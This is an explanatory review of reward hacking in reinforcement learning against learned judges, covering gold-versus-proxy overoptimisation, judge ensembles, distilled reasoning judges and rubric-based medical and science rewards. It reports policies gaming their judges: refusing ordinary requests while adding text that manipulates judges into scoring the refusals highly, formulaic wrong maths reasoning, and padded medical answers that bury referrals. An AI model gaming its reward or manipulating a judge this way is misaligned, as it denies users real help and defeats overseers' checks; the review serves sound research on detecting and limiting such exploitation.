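Training on win rates avoided both problems in the published examples. Wang and colleagues argue that it works because win rates are more spread out than ordinary scores, so GRPO magnifies trivial differences less. But GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too, so the wider spread can't be the whole explanation. Win rates also limit the effect of one extreme score. An image that far outscores seven nearly equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65 with ordinary scores, but only 1.53 with win rates if the judge ranks all eight images consistently.

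A further experiment tested the effects of the method and the judge separately. Converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift toward dark images, so the method seems to explain most of the stability. But it raised the UniGenBench score by only 0.7 points. Switching to the model that compares images directly added another 5.1 points, so most of the gain in matching prompts seems to come from the change of judge.

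Five people checked 400 of Gemini's judgements, and Gemini agreed with their majority 83% of the time. That supports using UniGenBench to test whether images match their prompts, but nobody rated the trained generators' images overall. Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the pairwise results at random during training, which lowered the UniGenBench score by only 1.5 points. Random mistakes tend to average out, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of systematic mistakes.

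### Retraining the reward

Another approach is to train the reward on newer images. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing rewards predict human preferences on an unfamiliar benchmark. HPS was right 54.6% of the time, PickScore 57.4%, and the newer HPSv3 59.4%, compared with 74.0% for HPSv3 on its own test data.

*HPSv3++* (2026) updates HPSv3 with 212,000 comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator. Annotators judged separately how attractive each image was and how well it matched the prompt. The new reward also takes the stage of reinforcement learning as an input, so its scoring can adjust as the generator changes.

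Training FLUX.1-dev for 500 steps with the old reward lowered GenEval from 0.870 to 0.825, while training with the new one raised it to 0.903. CLIPScore fell from 0.271 to 0.263 under the old reward and further, to 0.246, under the new one. With the new reward, the generator got better at placing the requested objects, but its images matched the full prompt less well, at least by CLIP's measure. On SDXL, an older generator, GenEval fell under both rewards, though less under the new one.

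Twelve people compared Qwen-Image models trained on the two rewards, using 100 prompts, and chose the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the new reward is better than the old one, but not that training on it improves Qwen-Image, because the original model wasn't one of the options. The published examples also come from step 300, before CLIPScore fell sharply. *HPSv3++* acknowledges that both rewards become easier to exploit under aggressive training settings.

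Kao and colleagues replaced the single score with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a vision-language model checks one by one. They derived the criteria from just 256 human comparisons and used them to train the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The results below are for short prompts on two benchmarks of how well images follow instructions:

| Training reward | TIIF | UniGenBench++ |
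|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 61.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 58.8 |
| Rubric learned from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 62.7 |

Training on HPSv3 improved one benchmark and worsened the other, so the conclusion would depend on which one a paper reported. Training on the rubric improved both. When thirty people chose among images from the original generator and three trained versions, they picked the rubric-trained version's images 44.8% of the time, against 25% by chance.

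The rubric also suggests where some of the rewards' biases come from. Its most heavily weighted criterion concerns realistic and sophisticated lighting, and another puts composition and atmosphere above correct text or object counts when an image is much more attractive. Kao and colleagues extracted these criteria from people's choices, so even a reward that predicted those choices perfectly might sometimes prefer a beautiful image with the wrong number of objects.

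## Small judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

Human ratings of trained policies are expensive, which is why the studies of image generators collected so few. A cheaper option is to replace the human raters with a strong model. Researchers use the strong model to label comparisons, train a smaller judge on those labels, and train a policy against the smaller judge. They treat the strong model's scores of the policy as the truth, so they can see at every step whether the policy is improving or only exploiting the smaller judge. This works only if the policy's outputs don't fool the strong model too.

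### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their "gold" judge was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO.

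The proxy's score kept rising as optimisation went on, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and R(d) the gain in gold score. Two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a measures how much the policy gains as it starts to move, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well.

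Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·d.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws per prompt. The gain at the peak is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score, and it disappears by d = 5. If a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20, with a gain of 1.8 standard deviations that disappears by d = 12.2.

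The exact formulas probably matter less than the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The formula fit well, but a simple quadratic in d fit about as well.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

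Developers can also retrain the proxy as the policy changes. If a and b stay the same in each round and the distances add up, splitting a run into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the gain. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but didn't test it.

In these experiments, the gold judge is right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this design leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people actually want. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

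### Larger judges and more data

Larger judges still help with current models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the design for creative writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on votes for stories posted to Reddit. It labelled story pairs to train Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge picked the better of two new stories from the policy, and DPO then trained the policy on these choices.

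They measured quality with Elo ratings, as in chess, based on the gold judge's comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the highest rating was 1,488 when the judge had 4 billion parameters, 1,549 when it had 8 billion and 1,719 when it had 14 billion, so making the judge larger than the policy still improved the results. On the usual Elo scale, the 170-point gap between the top two ratings corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. But a high gold rating didn't guarantee varied writing. When the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge reached its highest rating, 94% of the outputs opened with the same line.

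The benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in gold score from M comparisons:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold score, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes normally distributed gold scores. M comparisons contain at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. Even a perfect judge trained on them can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M responses, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If p = 1 and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by just 37%.

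Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the results hardly distinguish the two. Curves proportional to M or its square root fit much worse. They didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning.

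### Combining several judges

If judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should make exploitation harder. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the gold judge's labels to imitate human error.

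With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to 75% when they were noisy. The gold score never fell with the lowest-score or penalty rules, but it did fall with the mean when labels were noisy. With PPO, ensembles also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a fall. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar gold scores from full ensembles and from a single model with three output layers, which takes less compute.

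These results may be too favourable to ensembles. The five reward models learned from the gold judge's labels, and the same judge then measured the outcome, so an error in those labels would not show up as a failure.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons instead. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more of their errors, so ensembles worked better when their members came from different runs.

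Eisenstein and colleagues found that even in those ensembles, every reward model made similar errors on some kinds of output. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, policies trained on summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats, and the reward models shared errors in all three cases.

A formula in Afrin and Shihab (2026), *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, gives the effect of shared errors. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

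σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five judges with independent errors cuts the variance to 20% of one judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated a correlation of about 0.95 for Qwen3 models, at which averaging five judges would still leave 96% of the variance.

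Comparing the judges' scores also can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every judge gives confident answers an extra point. The scores and the amount of disagreement are the same whether confident answers really are one point better or every judge overrates them by a point. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, and show that a single stronger judge can't distinguish the two cases without some assumption about its own errors.

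*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on an ensemble of unbiased rewards approaches the best possible gold score as the ensemble grows. It also proves that if the rewards share a bias, the policy approaches the optimum for the biased reward.

Using judges from different developers doesn't always prevent exploitation either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a policy on grade-school mathematics, using as the reward the average judgement of four language models (the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families). The average kept rising after accuracy began to collapse, because the policy had learned to write formulaic reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even though the answers were wrong. The researchers noticed the collapse only because they had the true answers.

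### Judges that reason before scoring

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, tend to be more accurate judges than models that give a score directly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are also better at training policies.

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI whose reasoning anyone can read. It scored outputs from 0 to 9 for how well they carried out the user's instruction. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned from about 164,000 of its judgements. Judges without reasoning (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) learned to give the score directly. Judges with reasoning (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) first learned to reproduce both the gold judge's reasoning and its score, a step known as distillation. They then trained with GRPO to bring their scores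 closer to the gold judge's. This second stage mostly taught them to write well-formed judgements, cutting the share of malformed ones from 5–10% to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, the gold judge scored the policies' outputs on 1,000 held-out prompts.

With judges that didn't reason, the results resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually got the highest possible score from their training judge, while the gold score rose and then fell steeply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with that judge, and none stopped the policy from exploiting it.

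With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly, and ended very high. (The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge did worse. The gold score eventually fell, though less than with a judge of the same size that didn't reason.)

By the gold score alone, this was a clear case of policy transfer, because policies trained on a small judge's scores also got higher scores from a much stronger judge on new prompts.

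### High scores for refusing to answer

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 example outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to accept the refusal as correct.

No human panel rated these outputs, but they are clearly not an improvement, because a person who makes a harmless request gains nothing from a refusal. Needless refusals also scored well with the harmlessness reward that Lee and colleagues studied, but in that study a held-out reward scored them negatively. Here the held-out judge made the same mistake as the training judge. In the two-judge model, this corresponds to a gain that is almost entirely shared bias.

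The gold judge had explicit instructions to prevent this. Early trials had produced similar outputs, so Liu and colleagues had already put markers in the judge's prompt to show where each output started and ended. They told the judge to treat everything between the markers as part of the output, and to consider an output very poor if it was written to manipulate the judge into giving a high score. They then changed the format, content and structure of the prompt, and added rules aimed at this pattern. The judge still scored the refusals highly. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b to resist instructions hidden in the text it reads.

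A separate benchmark didn't expose the problem either. Arena-Hard-V2 uses a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each output with that of a baseline model instead of giving it a score. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions. The table gives win rates after a correction for length and formatting:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
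|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a reasoning judge that gives scores | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

The policy that refused ordinary requests won 89.6% of its creative writing comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 and far more than a model nearly nine times its size from the same family. The policy in the second row, trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that picks the better of two outputs, misled GPT-4.1 in similar ways and nearly matched o3 on both sets. Without the correction for length and formatting, it won 99.2% and 97.2% of comparisons, more than any other model.

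The Qwen policies didn't do nearly as well on this benchmark, so what fools gpt-oss-120b doesn't always fool GPT-4.1. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may resist this strategy. But training a policy against a newer judge would be a search for that judge's weaknesses.

In this kind of experiment, a fall in the gold score is more informative than a rise. If the training judge's score rises while the gold score falls, the two judges disagree about the new outputs, and the stronger one is probably right.

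### Whether the small judge inherited the blind spot

One explanation is that the small judge picked up the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained several other judges that help to test this. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
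|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell steeply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, distilled from short reasoning | 79.9 | Mostly fell |
| 8B, distilled from medium reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, highest for Qwen2.5 |
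| 4B, distilled from long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a very high level |
| 8B, distilled from long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a very high level |

Reasoning alone did not stop policies from exploiting the judge. When judges learned to reason through GRPO without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, the policies trained against them scored highly only with those judges. An unmodified Qwen3-4B used as a reasoning judge also soon gave its policies higher scores, but the gold judge's scores improved very little.

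Giving the small judge the gold judge's criteria didn't prevent exploitation either. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used it both in its own training and when scoring the policy. This judge agreed with the gold judge more than any other in the table, but policies still exploited it in ways that the gold judge marked down.

Liu and colleagues trained three judges to reproduce reasoning that averaged about 43, 200 and 982 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The length mattered a great deal, and judges that learned longer reasoning tended to produce policies with higher gold scores.

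These results fit the idea that distillation made the small judge fail where the gold judge fails. A policy exploits whichever blind spot it finds first. If the small judge has many blind spots that the gold judge doesn't share, the policy will probably find one of those, and the gold score falls. When there are few, training continues until the policy finds one that both judges share, and the gold score rises. That would also explain why the gold score took 700 steps or more to rise sharply.

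This doesn't prove that the blind spot came from the gold judge. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and still preferred the Llama policy's outputs. It comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, which may explain the resemblance, but the weakness could also be common to many language models. In that case, the Qwen3 judges had it from the start, and distillation only removed other weaknesses that policies would have found sooner. Liu and colleagues could test this by having the unmodified Qwen3 models and the judges trained without distillation score the refusals. If those models also scored them highly, the blind spot didn't come from the gold judge.

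On either explanation, the closer imitation made the gold judge less useful as a check. It detected exploitation of every judge that didn't reason, but not of the judges most similar to it.

### Why agreement on fixed outputs didn't predict the result

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge did (87.8 versus 85.9). Yet gold scores fell sharply for policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge and rose sharply for those trained with the distilled judge. Agreement on ordinary outputs is a poor predictor of which unusual outputs a judge will overrate, and training steers the policy toward those outputs.

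Raychev and colleagues also found that agreement was a poor guide to how good a policy a judge would train, but in their experiments the reasoning judges did worse. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed pairs of stories. But judges that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons, by 126 Elo points on average. In a separate experiment, they saved copies of one reasoning judge at several stages of its training. A copy that was right 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later copy that was right 82.3% of the time.

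The two studies differ in task, training algorithm and other ways, but the most notable difference is whether the gold judge reasoned before answering. In Liu and colleagues' study it did, and the best small judges had learned its reasoning. In Raychev and colleagues' study it answered directly, so there was no reasoning to learn, and the small judges that also answered directly did best. In both studies, the highest gold scores came from training policies with the small judges that worked most like the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues note that part of the advantage may come from this resemblance rather than better writing. They had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, and it preferred the story from the policy trained with a direct-answering judge in 42. That is close to an even split, though 80 pairs are too few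 to rule out a modest difference.

Their main runs covered about 460 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the rapid rise in gold score began only after 700 steps, so a 460-step run would have ended before it. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, but a short run can stop before the policy finds outputs that its judges score too highly.

Standard benchmarks have the same limitation. *R-Align* (2026) used two reasoning judges with similar benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The scores that each judge gave the policy rose steadily during training. On tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

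## Rubric scores checked by a panel of stronger models

When a judge gives an answer one overall score, it is hard to tell which part of the judgement went wrong. A rubric written for the particular question makes this easier, because the judge marks each weighted criterion as met or not met. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

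R = (sum of w for positive criteria met + sum of |w| for faults avoided) / (sum of |w| for all criteria).

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for listing three possible causes, 2 for advising a visit to a doctor and −2 for inventing a statistic. Raw scores range from −2 to 10, so adding 2 and dividing by 12 rescales them to between 0 and 1. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores (5 + 2)/12 = 0.58. An answer that lists the causes and advises a visit to a doctor, but never mentions an ambulance, scores (3 + 2 + 2)/12, which is also 0.58.

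A policy can raise its rubric score without improving if the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### A weak judge and a strong one

The team, at the AI data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from the RubricHub dataset, and language models wrote their criteria. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in the earlier study of reasoning judges. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored the policy's answers, but its scores were not used in training. The panel used the same rubrics, weights and instructions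 as the training judge, so any gap between their scores comes from how the models applied the rubrics.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met now but not at the previous checkpoint. They defined the exploitation rate as

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

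Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 2, 3 and 1. All three panel models reject the first, two reject the second, and none reject the third. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 2/6, or 33%. Under a majority rule it would be 5/6, or 83%, so requiring unanimity gives a cautious estimate.

The table shows how each judge compared with the panel's majority verdicts before training, and the exploitation rate during training. All figures are percentages.

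| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel | Criteria wrongly credited | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 39 → 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 63 → 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19–28, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judge's score kept rising, but the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters had higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 points.

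On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score also rose and then fell when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. It went from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then dropped to 0.277 by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Much of the early gain from the weak judge was therefore real, and about four fifths of it remained at step 450.

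The exploitation rate's level is harder to interpret than its rise. The panel credits the starting model with about 29% of the medical criteria by weight. If gpt-oss-120b wrongly credits 4.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejects 3.2%, roughly 16% of the credits it gives are wrong before any training. The rate measured during training was 15–21%, so the wrong credits may be ordinary mistakes that the policy never learned to exploit. The same calculation gives about 32% for GPT-4o-mini, far below the 65% its rate reached.

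The panel may also be wrong when it disagrees with the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. The panel models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 and gpt-oss-120b scored 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Panel models can also share blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

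Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with newer policies. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as a check. On the hardest HealthBench questions, GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. In science, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every one hit the length limit. Yang and colleagues note that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make one fall while the other rises. A bias that affects only certain outputs could do this if those outputs became more common.

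The remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no trick works every time. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave it late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

Using several training judges can also help, but a plain average may not be enough. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and discarding answers the judges disagreed about did better than any single judge on both HealthBench and the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

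### Three kinds of marking error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They sorted the errors into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. For instance, a criterion might require an explanation of at least three items, and the judge would accept an answer that merely mentioned several.
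- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a claim without the reason or qualification that the criterion required.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or an answer on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each kind were similar for both judges and changed little during training. The first kind persisted even though the judge's instructions were to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of rubric marking. That seems plausible, although GPT-5.4, one of the panel models, wrote the descriptions of the errors, and the categories overlap. A missing explanation, for example, could belong to either of the first two.

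*MetaRubric* (2026) tests for such errors more directly. It edits an answer to remove the evidence a criterion requires, then checks whether the judge still gives credit for that criterion.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfectly accurate judge would still miss faults that the rubric doesn't mention. To look for these, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the final medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b with the starting model's answers to the same 500 questions. The panel judged each pair with and without the rubric.

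With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On 432 questions, a majority of the panel picked a clear winner both ways, and on 304 of them the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it. These are the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
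|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Using the stronger training judge roughly halved the drop in overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four-fifths in science.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778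 characters.

However, the panel's preference without the rubric partly reflects its instructions. It had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to grade factual correctness by the number of errors, with 5 points for one or two and 3 points for three or four. A longer answer can therefore lose points even if the same share of its claims is wrong, and that seems to have happened. As answers to a question met more of the criteria for including something, they made more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed.

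In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how much such instructions matter. They used the same medical data and starting model, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. One of their experimental policies won 20.7% of comparisons with the starting model under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and 88.6% under instructions from another paper. The policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward won 3.1% under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions. They don't report its result under the other instructions, so the 3.1% may also depend heavily on which instructions the judge was given.

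Judges can still disagree without a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used two judges without a rubric to compare policies before and after rubric training. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, and in creative writing both preferred the trained one almost every time. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained policy, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs. Giving such judges a reference answer may help. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges with a reference answer but no rubric both scored the policy higher after rubric training, though one did so by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

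### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

Criteria written by physicians are a better test of whether medical answers got worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions and tested it on HealthBench with two sets of criteria. The first set was detailed and specific to each question, like the training rubrics. The second was a separate set that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised the score on the question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the score on the physician criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

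The paper attributes this to the way the reward adds up the criteria. As in the chest pain example, an answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easier ones. Edits to the untrained model's answers support this explanation. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

To test this explanation, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed other parts of the reward:

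| Reward used for training | Physician criteria | Detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers were hardly better, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. The last two changes recovered about a third of the loss or slightly more, which is good evidence that adding up criteria separately causes some of the harm. But both policies still scored far below the untrained model, so omissions from the rubrics probably matter too.

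Ryu and colleagues addressed the omissions by also penalising content that is unnecessary or false. Their method splits an answer into sentences and calculates its precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the ordinary rubric score, so an answer needs to score well on both to get a high reward. For instance, a rubric score of 0.8 with a precision of 0.2 gives a reward of 0.32.

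The resulting policy won 68.0% of comparisons with the starting model, and its answers averaged about 3,500 characters, compared with 9,200 under the ordinary reward. It met slightly fewer of the rubric's criteria (32.5% against 35.7%). Adding two criteria to the rubric, one for necessity and one for correctness, raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 4.3%. The rubrics have about 26 criteria per question, so two more probably had little effect on the total. The judge's instructions favoured concise and accurate answers, so the 68% partly reflects how closely the new reward matched the test. But the policy won 84.8% of comparisons under the other paper's instructions.

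### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no judge. It compares the probability the policy assigns to a good answer with and without the rubric in its context.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The same policy then calculates how probable those answers are with the rubric and without it. The gap is

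Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question and rubric)],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ averages −1.1 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.2, which means that removing the rubric makes each token about 18% less probable on average. As the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero.

Across checkpoints, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then stalled or reversed, while with gpt-oss-120b it kept closing to the end. The gap always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas nothing in GPT-4o-mini's score indicated that training should stop.

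The gap depends on how good the policy's answers are when it can see the rubric. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, far above the 0.38 the policy reached without the rubric. Answer length doesn't explain how the gap changed, since answers lengthened most in the runs where the gap stalled.

Stopping at the gap's peak had only a small practical benefit in these experiments. Across three policy sizes in medicine, it gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% below when stopping at the peak of the training judge's score. Each setting had only one training run.

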